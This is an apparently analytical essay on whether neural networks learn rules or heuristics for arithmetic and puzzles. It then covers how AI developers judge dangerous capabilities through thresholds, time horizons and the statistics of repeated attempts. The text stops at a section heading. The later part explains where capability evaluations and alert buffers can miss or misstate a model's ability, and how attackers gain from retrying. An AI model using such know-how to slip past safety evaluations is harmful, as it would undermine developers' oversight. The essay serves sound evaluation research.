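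Sometimes training doesn't produce even good heuristics. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. It got about 81 percent of digits right but fewer than 1 percent of whole answers. The errors were concentrated in the middle of the answer. If they had been spread evenly and independently over the eight digits, about 19 percent of answers would have been entirely right. The network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, later learned the third-lowest, and never learned the other four. Neither longer training nor a 12-layer network helped.

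The middle digits are hard because they depend on so many others. In the much smaller product 12 × 34, the units column contains 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column contains 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives a digit of 0 and a carry of 1. The hundreds column contains 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, or 4, so the answer is 408. Each column's total, including any carry from the previous column, determines both the digit to write and the carry for the next column. The totals here are 8, 10 and 4.

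Bai and colleagues changed the training in two ways, each of which solved the problem. The first was implicit chain of thought, a method developed by Deng and colleagues. The training examples initially included the intermediate steps, and the researchers removed a few more tokens of working at each stage until only the question and answer remained. A network of the same size then got 100 percent of 1,000 new products right without writing any working. The second method never included the working in the examples. Instead, it added a small extra output to predict each column's running total and penalised errors in both that prediction and the answer, which raised accuracy to 99 percent.

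The successful networks were as small as the one that failed, so the failure came from how that network was trained rather than from a limit on what it could represent. Ordinary training can still work, since MathGLM's largest version, with far more parameters and data, scored 94.9 percent on products of this size. A low, flat accuracy curve may therefore mean only that this particular training has stalled.

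The networks from both methods also attended to the right pairs of digits in an organised pattern. Bai and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to estimate a quantity from a network's activations. The probe recovered the running totals much more accurately from the network trained with disappearing steps than from the failed network.

### Finding a value and showing that the model uses it

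A probe shows that information is present, but the answer may not depend on it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a clear example. They trained ten-layer networks to find one digit of a number written in another base. To find the second digit from the right of 100 in base 7, for instance, one can divide 100 by 7, round down to 14, and take the remainder after dividing by 7 again, which is 0. (In base 7, 100 is written 202.) The formula for a number *N*, base *B* and position *D*, counting from 0 at the right, is

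digit = ⌊*N* / *B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and "mod" means taking the remainder.

The networks averaged 99.83 percent accuracy on combinations of number and base that they hadn't seen in training. At the place where the networks read the position *D*, probes recovered *B*^*D* almost perfectly and *N* / *B*^*D* with an *R*² of 0.96. A researcher might reasonably conclude that the networks work through the formula, calculating the quotient there and passing it to the output.

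Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing what the output received from that place with what it would have received in a different problem. If the output were receiving the quotient, using a problem with a different *N* or *B* should have changed the answer, but it never did. When the other problem differed only in *D*, the networks gave that problem's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The route therefore carried only the requested position, even though the quotient was readable at its source.

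A probe could read some of these quantities even before training, in some cases nearly as well as afterwards. A random network already mixes its inputs in many ways, and a probe can probably find a mixture that resembles the quotient. The test therefore shows that a successful probe isn't enough to conclude that a network calculates its answers the way the formula suggests. It doesn't show that the networks lack the rule, since they could combine the number, base and position later on. A wider search found mostly separate routes that met at the output.

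Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, ran a similar test on multiplication and got a different result. They trained six-layer networks on a million products of numbers with up to four digits. Without spaces between the digits, a network got 1 percent of answers right. With spaces, three runs reached 78, 80 and 89 percent. The spaces may help by giving the network a separate position in which to prepare each digit. Without them, it has to represent one digit and predict the next at the same position. A version that wrote out its intermediate steps reached 100 percent.

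The networks with spaces learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last. A network with a middling score had therefore mastered some digits and was still failing on others, so its score averaged over the digits within a single answer.

To find out whether the best network used carries, the researchers paired problems that had the same or nearly the same sum of products in one column but different carries into it. If the products in a column add up to 42, for example, a carry of 10 makes the total 52 and the digit 2, while a carry of 5 makes the total 47 and the digit 7. For one middle column, they copied the activation at the space before the digit from the problem with a carry of 5 into the one with a carry of 10. When they did this after the fifth of the six layers, the network produced the digit for the smaller carry in 84 percent of cases.

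The network evidently used something that depended on the carry, though it may have been the column's total rather than the carry itself. Changing the same kind of location worked only partly for some other columns. Even so, this result is much better evidence of a procedure than a probe alone would be. Satariyan and colleagues don't think the result contradicts Nikankin and colleagues, whose language models had never trained on a format that gave the carry its own place.

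### Whether changed training produces a rule

Neither multiplication study shows that its networks could multiply longer numbers, as someone who knows long multiplication can. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a network that could do so. It disputes Bai and colleagues' diagnosis on the grounds that each step of long multiplication on paper involves only two digits and a carry. On this view, the distant connections come from how researchers lay out the numbers.

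The paper's alternative is a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each update repeatedly using only nearby cells. With 321 parameters, it learned to multiply and stayed 100 percent accurate on numbers 683 times as long as those in training. Transformers given the same layout failed. A network can therefore learn a rule for multiplication from examples, though this one's design helped a lot by allowing only local steps.

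The choice of training examples can also decide whether a network learns a rule or a heuristic. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them, to identify which pairs of points were connected by a path. On new random graphs of 20 points, the transformers almost always classified every pair correctly. They almost always misclassified at least one pair when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten points, or two separate groups of ten with every pair in a group linked.

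Ye and colleagues traced the failure to a heuristic that treats two points as connected if both have many links. This often works in a random graph, where well-linked points tend to belong to the same large cluster. In the two separate groups, every point has nine links, so the heuristic wrongly treats points in different groups as connected.

A simplified transformer with *L* layers can provably follow paths of up to 3^*L* links, because each layer can triple the distance covered. Two layers can therefore follow nine links, enough for a chain of ten points. Which method the network learns depends on the training data. Graphs with paths within the network's reach strengthen the path-following method. Graphs with longer paths strengthen the heuristic, because the network can't trace those paths but can reduce its loss by guessing from the number of links.

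When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with longer paths from training, both simplified and standard transformers learned the path-following method and did better on unfamiliar kinds of graph. But they also proved that a simplified two-layer network with no negative weights must fail on some graph that contains a path of ten links, so even with this method it has learned a rule only for graphs with shorter paths.

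## Error patterns of finished language models

After training ends, a model's accuracy can still form a gradual curve when plotted against problem size. MathGLM's scores fell gradually as multiplication problems got longer, and Marcus took the decline as a sign that the model had no algorithm. Other researchers have since made similar arguments about much larger models. The best replies come from people who examined the models' wrong answers as well as their accuracy scores.

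### From falling accuracy to missing rules

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested OpenAI's models of the time on multiplication, logic puzzles and picking numbers from a list. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the working. They concluded that these models match parts of a problem to parts they have already seen, without learning a general procedure.

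Some of the evidence came from the models' written working. When the models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82.3 percent of their correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error, so those answers can't have come from the written steps alone.

They also argued mathematically that errors compound until accuracy on long problems nears zero, but the same would happen to a learner who has the rule and sometimes slips. The failure just beyond the practised sizes is much better evidence that the rule is missing, because there is no reason for random slips to start there.

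Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero once the puzzle was hard enough. Near that point the models wrote less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for two of the puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, made no difference.

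Marcus, in Communications of the ACM, took this as a warning that a model can solve the four-disc puzzle without having a general solution. He conceded that many people also fail with eight discs, but argued that we build computers to be more reliable than people. It is fair to expect this of computers, but the expectation is irrelevant to whether the model has a rule.

Because each extra disc doubles the number of moves, even rare slips soon ruin most answers. A player who knew the method perfectly but slipped on 0.5 percent of moves would solve 86 percent of five-disc puzzles, 28 percent of eight-disc puzzles and under 1 percent of ten-disc puzzles. But a constant slip rate doesn't explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. According to Marcus, it solved fewer than 80 percent of seven-disc puzzles and hardly any with eight. A constant slip rate that gave 80 percent on seven discs would give about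 64 percent on eight, and one that gave 50 percent on seven would give about 25 percent on eight.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes much of the collapse to the test. It argues that models may cut an answer short because they predict they will run out of space, and that some of the puzzles may have had no solution. Shojaee's team had found that the models mostly stopped well below their length limits, though this doesn't rule out a model stopping early on a list it predicts will be too long. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, cite a further finding that the same models could write a Python function that solves the whole puzzle. Such programs are easy to find online, so a model could write one from memory and still be unable to follow it.

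### Failing with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a task that left them nothing to work out. The prompt listed five-letter words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

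Sinha and colleagues attributed the errors to execution, because the models had the plan and the facts and could do a single step. But the error rate was not constant. When the researchers edited the record of earlier turns, accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals rose. A model that has made mistakes is apparently more likely to make others. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem.

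The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If slips were independent, those limits would correspond to about one slip in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude. The result shows that accuracy can fall steeply with length even when the model can do every step. It doesn't show that models have rules for harder problems, because looking up and adding is a very simple procedure.

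### Where long additions go wrong

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to add two numbers and write just the answer, using 100 random problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model's accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers got longer, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code. It then usually wrote a short program.

Two kinds of error explained most of the wrong answers:

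- **Misalignment.** The model adds the numbers as if one of them had moved sideways. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but if the first number moves one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,679,006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum. A random answer would do so only about once in 50,000 times.
- **Close carry.** The model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. The first wrong digit in the answer is therefore one too high or one too low.

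Misaligned numbers and mistakes on close carries together accounted for 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's errors were mostly on close carries, while the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because it reads digits in groups of three and other lengths leave a shorter group at the end. Some of the unevenness in its accuracy curve therefore comes from this grouping.

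To test whether carry slips were independent, the researchers selected problems with exactly 15 borderline columns, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many of these columns the model got right before its first slip. If the chance of a slip is always *p*, the chance of getting exactly *i* columns right before the first slip is *p*(1 − *p*)^*i*. With *p* at 5 percent, for example, 5 percent of problems would go wrong at the first borderline column, 4.75 percent at the second, and 46 percent would have no slip. The models' results were often close to this pattern, especially Gemma 3 27B's, although several models slipped less often on the last borderline column.

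Bie and colleagues concluded that the models rely on "error-prone strategies" and have not learned a reliable way to add. The models' particular trouble with columns that add up to 9 or 10 is evidence against a more sympathetic explanation, that they use the method taught in school and occasionally drop a carry. A person who forgets carries would forget them after columns that add up to 14 or 17 as well as 10, and would have no special trouble with a column that adds up to 9. Columns of 9 and 10 are hard for someone who writes the answer from the left and has to judge whether the digits further right will produce a carry.

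In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found signs of this method inside Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. For each digit of the answer, they calculated how much the columns to its right contribute. If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11, they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1. The model's activations varied smoothly with this quantity. Errors were concentrated where it was close to a whole number, because a little noise could turn 1.97 into 2.01 and change the carry from 1 to 2. Probes could often recover the correct digit when the model wrote the wrong one, and the researchers used these signals to correct some of the errors.

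An estimate like this works for most sums of any length, but it isn't a rule. When several columns in a row each add up to 9, the model has to distinguish 0.999 from 1.000, and every further 9 makes the difference ten times smaller. Long runs of nines are rare in random problems, so failures on them would barely lower the model's score on a random test.

Writing out the steps may keep long chains of carries from lowering a model's accuracy. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three versions of a model wrote out their additions. Their accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, but among numbers of the same length it did not fall steadily as the chain of carries got longer. Column addition should produce this pattern, because a carry that travels through six columns takes six easy steps.

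Multiplication errors follow a different pattern. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models on 16,991 products. In small Qwen models, wrong digits near the right-hand end of the answer usually had the correct parity (odd or even), such as a 4 in place of a 6. Dropping a carry of 1 would have changed the parity. The models evidently track a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value, which resembles the neurons Nikankin's team found that respond to remainders. Further to the left, errors were more often off by one, as a carrying mistake would be. The same model can therefore make errors that look like a heuristic's near the right-hand end of an answer and like slips further left.

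### Small errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, proposed an alternative to collapsing reasoning and missing rules. They compare the real model with an imaginary one that does the task perfectly, and assume that the two have only slightly different parameters. Their argument goes like this:

1. To write each digit of a sum, the model needs to attend to only two digits and a carry. A real model also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and the resulting errors add up over the length of the problem.
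2. The model outputs whichever token is closest to its internal result. A small error therefore has no effect, and a wrong token appears only when the error passes a threshold.
3. The whole answer is right if the largest error during the writing stays below the threshold. The typical size of that largest error grows in proportion to the length of the problem, *c*.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the accuracy *a* is

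*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. The formula gives the probability that the sum of *q* squared random errors stays below the threshold. The parameter *r* measures the noise per token. The parameter *q* is the number of directions in which an error can point, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to

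*a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

The next table uses this version with an invented noise level, *r* = 0.001. The last column shows the results for independent slips at a constant rate, with the rate chosen so that the two columns agree at length 30.

| Length of problem | Accuracy if small errors add up (%) | Accuracy if slips are independent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 88 |
| 20 | 92 | 77 |
| 30 | 67 | 67 |
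| 40 | 46 | 59 |
| 60 | 24 | 45 |
| 100 | 10 | 26 |

Raju and Netrapalli report that independent slips fit their data poorly. As in the middle column, accuracy stayed near 100 percent on short problems and then fell quickly as problems got longer. A constant slip rate can't produce that plateau, because it lowers accuracy from the first step. They also argue that errors at different steps are related, since the model uses the same slightly wrong parameters every time.

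This can be true even though carry slips look independent, because Bie's team tested the pattern of slips within problems of similar length. A model could slip on 1 percent of borderline columns in 20-digit sums and 5 percent in 75-digit sums, with the slips scattered at random within each sum. It would pass the test, but its accuracy would fall faster with length than a constant slip rate allows.

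Raju and Netrapalli tried the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included reversing a list, adding in binary and multiplying 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. For the Tower of Hanoi, they supplied an algorithm, kept the number of discs at ten and asked for only the first *c* moves. Accuracy still fell to low levels as *c* grew, and the formula fitted the fall. They took this as evidence of accumulated random errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

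The formula failed completely in one case, when Gemini Pro added ordinary decimal numbers. The model's accuracy went up and down erratically with length. The researchers then told it, without using the word "addition", to split each number into digits, reverse the two lists, pair the digits, add each pair and carry. With these instructions, the formula fitted. They suggested that Pro normally uses different methods for different lengths, much as Siegler's children used different strategies for different sums.

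I would not rule out a simpler explanation.

Most of Gemini Pro's addition errors in Bie's study were misalignments. The new prompt has Pro pair the digits one by one, which makes them harder to misalign, so it may have removed these errors without changing how often Pro switched methods. Comparing Pro's written working at different lengths would help settle this.

The meaning of *q* is also doubtful. Even excluding the fit for Pro on ordinary addition, the fitted values run from 0.56 to 13.9, and a value below 1 makes little sense for a count of the directions an error can take. A version of the formula that treats the errors as unrelated, so that their total grows with the square root of length, fitted about equally well on average.

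A good fit to the formula doesn't prove that a model has a rule either, because a collection of heuristics that stop working at different lengths could also produce a plateau followed by a fall. The formula assumes that the model is nearly perfect, which Marcus and Dziri's team dispute.

Changing the prompt gave more direct evidence of execution errors. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash label every digit with its place by writing numbers as polynomials, so that 347 became 3*x*² + 4*x* + 7. Flash's fitted curve falls to 50 percent when the second number has about 8 digits with the original multiplication prompt, and about 17 digits with the labels. The larger Pro model reached only 12 or so with the original prompt. Flash's parameters were the same throughout, so its earlier failures on numbers of 10 or 15 digits did not show that it was unable to compute such products. Both prompts spelled out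 a method, but the methods differed, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

A model that makes random errors should usually get the same step right on another attempt, while one that has the wrong method for that step should keep making the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé tested this on two of Shojaee's puzzles. They supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time, showing the model only the current position.

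On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 percent on any move. Taking a majority vote over several attempts almost eliminates errors like these. At an 8 percent error rate, a majority vote over 11 attempts is wrong about once in 12,000 times, even if all the wrong answers are the same.

In Checkers Jumping, by contrast, where two rows of pieces swap places, most moves were almost free of errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time on the larger puzzles. Majority voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If each vote is wrong 55 percent of the time, a majority of 11 votes is wrong 63 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 votes is wrong 84 percent.

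Some of these repeated errors, which look like gaps in a rule, disappeared when the model had to plan eight moves ahead. A method that combined such plans let o4-mini solve 76 percent of puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, where working one move at a time had failed. A model can therefore repeat a mistake on a move that it can get right with a little more context. The hard moves also differed from model to model.

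In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 32 attempts at each of thousands of arithmetic problems, with numbers of one to ten digits. Some problems were in base 7, which uses the same methods as ordinary arithmetic but carries at 7 instead of 10. Every ordinary addition problem had at least one correct answer among the 32 attempts, but an average of 40 percent of base-7 multiplication problems had none.

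Low first-attempt scores can have different causes. A small DeepSeek model got 8 percent of three-digit base-7 additions right on the first attempt and 98 percent within 32 attempts. If it had an 8 percent chance on every attempt at every problem, we would expect it to solve 93 percent by then, so its failures look like frequent random errors. But it never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits.

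A larger DeepSeek model was in between. On six-digit base-7 multiplication, it solved 14 percent of problems on the first attempt and 84 percent within 32 attempts. If it had a 14 percent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, it would have solved about 99 percent. Some problems were therefore probably much harder for it than others, though 50 problems are too few to measure its first-attempt accuracy precisely. Liu and colleagues caution that failing 32 times doesn't establish a permanent limit. An unreliable heuristic could also succeed once in 32 attempts, so a single success doesn't show that the model has a rule.

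### Newer models

The leading models in the two main 2026 studies date from 2025, so their scores are little evidence of how well current models add. Later results suggest that models now fail at higher levels of difficulty. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable up to the fifth or sixth level of difficulty on most of nine tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Shojaee's study, typically failed between the first and third levels on the harder tasks. Either fewer slips or better heuristics would raise the limit in this way.

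*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) gives more specific evidence of a procedure. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at rearranging stacks of blocks, and the length of its written working grew linearly with the number of steps. It also did well when the researchers disguised the problem, so it is less likely to have been recalling familiar solutions. We would expect linear growth from a model that works through the blocks one by one, but a model could also write longer working without depending on it.

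The clearest example of a slip in a newer model comes from counting. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash began to make mistakes once there were enough items to count. In 32 of 47 errors, its answer was exactly 100 too low. When asked only for the last digit of the count, it was right 233 times out of 240, on counts of up to 479. These results fit a model that counts correctly but loses track of a hundred along the way, since a model that was estimating would rarely get the last digit right. The model still made this error when it wrote its answer in words or with spaces between the digits, so the error must have arisen before it wrote the answer, perhaps in its working.

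## Judging whether a model has gained a dangerous capability

Researchers who study how models do arithmetic can leave open whether a model has a rule, but a company has to decide before releasing a model whether that model could help someone build a weapon or break into well-defended computers. Its evidence is mostly test scores, which have often risen gradually from one model to the next.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a policy for judging whether a model has gained a dangerous capability. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards.

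### The wording of the thresholds

All three companies define their thresholds by what a model could do or help someone do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach, has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

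Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar level for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the cost of that team.

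None of these thresholds is a test score or depends on whether the model uses a rule, a heuristic or recall. Each company therefore has to choose tests to stand in for the threshold and decide which results count as reaching it. It also has to set a cutoff even though the capability may have no natural break. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2025, it noted that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

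The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it can't promise to follow those recommendations alone.

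### Ruling a capability out

OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance for each of its automated tests, a score that suggests the model may have a dangerous capability. If a model scores below these thresholds, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability, or ask for a deeper study. The group also considers other evidence, such as how sound the tests are.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a recent example. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took four tests for the High level in biology:

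| Test | Indicative threshold (%) | Astra's score (%) | Score with refusals counted as right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't mean the model lacks the answer. The hands-on test has 60 questions. Astra's scores correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals, so it passes the threshold only if most of the refusals count as successes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, on this test. OpenAI's method, which counts refusals as successes, gives an upper bound because Astra might have got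 some of the refused questions wrong.

Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI ruled out the Critical level because Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests in another set, in which it had to predict the results of laboratory experiments. OpenAI acknowledged that three of these thresholds were difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Ruling out the capability therefore depends on the judgements that a model with the capability would do well on these tests and that the thresholds are low enough for such a model to reach.

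Google sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. The gap between the two is a safety buffer, and its size depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a score of 50 percent would indicate danger. If scores rise by about 6 points between full assessments, an alert at 44 percent would be just low enough. If they rose twice as fast, the alert would have to be at 38. Google says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds when progress speeds up. A sudden 20-point rise between assessments would take a model from just below either alert to above 50 percent.

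In 2024 Anthropic stopped setting tests in advance, because they could miss new risks or trigger too early. It also dropped a fixed buffer, which it couldn't predict reliably. In one area it had relied on rough predictions instead, and thought the risk small because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale (Anthropic 2026, policy update page). It now asks for a strong argument based on all the evidence, which is more flexible but makes the result harder for outsiders to check. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

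### Turning a gradual curve into one number

The best-known summary of how capable AI agents are comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it should complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert would take. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method:

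1. Have people do the tasks, to find out how long each one takes.
2. Run the model about eight times on each task.
3. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × log₂(*h*/*t*))),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80 percent. At that point the odds of success are 4 to 1, and since the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, the 80 percent horizon is *h* / 2^(1.39/*b*).

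Two models can have the same 50 percent horizon and very different curves. In this invented example, both have a horizon of one hour:

| Human time | Success with a shallow curve, *b* = 0.6 (%) | Success with a steep curve, *b* = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77 | 98 |
| 30 minutes | 65 | 88 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 50 |
| 4 hours | 23 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 8 | 0 |

The 80 percent horizons are 12 minutes for the shallow curve and 37 minutes for the steep one. The model with the steep curve would make a more dependable assistant, but the model with the shallow curve is more worrying where rare successes on long, dangerous tasks matter.

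The two horizons are not fully independent. METR (2026) points out that the curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately, and a model that gets better at long tasks can end up with a lower 80 percent horizon. Suppose the model with the shallow curve improves only on long tasks, and the new fit gives a 50 percent horizon of 66 minutes and a *b* of 0.5. Its 80 percent horizon falls from 12 minutes to just under 10, even though it hasn't become worse at any task.

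The fit can also misestimate the 50 percent horizon. *How to game the METR plot* examines Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes. The model succeeded almost 60 percent of the time on tasks of one to two hours, but never on tasks of two to four hours. A logistic curve can't drop that sharply without also being steep elsewhere, so the best fit across all tasks put the horizon lower than the results for one- to two-hour tasks suggest.

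Horizons are also an uncertain guide to future models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. A company that used them to set a safety buffer would get a very different buffer depending on which curve it chose.

Each point on the curve is also an average over tasks. The model with the shallow curve succeeds on 8 percent of 16-hour tasks, which could mean that it always solves a few of them or that it solves each of them occasionally.

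### Two models that score 8 percent

Suppose two models each score 8 percent on a test of 100 tasks. The first always solves the same eight tasks and never solves the others. The second has an 8 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the second model's chance of solving a given task at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.92^*k*. With 20 attempts this is 81 percent, so the second model will solve about 81 tasks at least once, while the first will still solve eight.

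The next table adds a third model, which has a 16 percent chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per task | Always solves 8 tasks | 8% chance on all 100 tasks | 16% chance on 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 34 | 29 |
| 20 | 8 | 81 | 48 |
| 50 | 8 | 98 | 50 |

Telling the first two models apart takes very little testing. If each model tries every task twice, the first will solve eight tasks both times, while the second will on average solve fewer than one task both times. Telling the second from the third takes more attempts because their totals stay fairly close at first.

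The difference matters most when someone can check a result and try again. An attacker with a private copy of a computer program can see whether each attack works and keep trying until one does. With an 8 percent chance per attempt, success takes 12 or 13 attempts on average. For such an attacker, the second model is close to one that can do almost everything on the test.

If a plan has three such steps and each has to work the first time, the second model completes it only about once in 2,000 tries, because 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08 is about 0.0005. If the attacker can check and repeat each step separately, the whole plan takes about 38 attempts on average. Repeated attempts help less when checking is slow or needs expertise that the user lacks. A novice who gets 20 different laboratory procedures from a model may have no way to tell which one is right.

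When only one attempt is possible, the first model could be the more dangerous of the two. If one of its eight tasks is a complete attack on a power grid, it will succeed on the first try. The average doesn't show this either, so evaluators need to check which tasks a model solves as well as how many.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra on ten long cyberattack exercises, reported that the model solved nine at least once and had an average success rate of 59 percent across all ten. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved six and averaged 27 percent. Dividing each average by the share of exercises solved suggests that Sol succeeded about 45 percent of the time on the exercises it could solve, and Astra about 66 percent. Astra could solve more exercises and was more reliable on those it could solve. The rise in the average alone would not show this, because either change could have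 caused it.

### What zero successes can exclude

If a model's true chance of success is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that would produce *n* straight failures at least 5 percent of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Twenty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 14 percent, 100 failures with up to 3 percent, and 1,000 failures with up to 0.3 percent. At 0.3 percent, a million attempts after release would produce about 3,000 successes.

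The number of attempts on each task matters as well as the total. A model that fails ten times on each of 100 tasks has failed 1,000 times, but it could still have a 26 percent chance of solving any particular task. In Liu and colleagues' arithmetic study, which made 32 attempts per problem, a model could still have a success rate of almost 9 percent on a problem it never solved.

The same formula applies to the tasks themselves. On another of Irregular's tests, Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. If those seven were a random sample of such challenges, Astra might still be able to solve up to 35 percent of all challenges of that kind.

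A model that fails under one set of conditions may still succeed under another. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning those with all their defences in place. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a well-protected browser and its source code, and ran up to 64 copies of the model together. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version that turned out to lack some of the usual defences, and after another 12 hours it broke into the official release. The two results don't conflict, because the targets differed, but anyone who had seen only Irregular's could have underestimated what Astra can do.

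In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how likely a model was to give a particular kind of harmful response to each request in a sample, even when the probability was tiny. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of requests, so they could forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. For example, if the largest probability were one in a million among 100 requests and one in 100,000 among 1,000, the trend would suggest about one in 100 among a million requests.

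The forecast uses information that a count of zero successes leaves out. But it assumes that later requests resemble the sample, and an attacker searching for the worst possible request doesn't choose requests at random. The forecast is also harder to apply to a long task, where success can take many forms and there is no single response whose probability researchers can easily calculate.

### Evidence beyond the average

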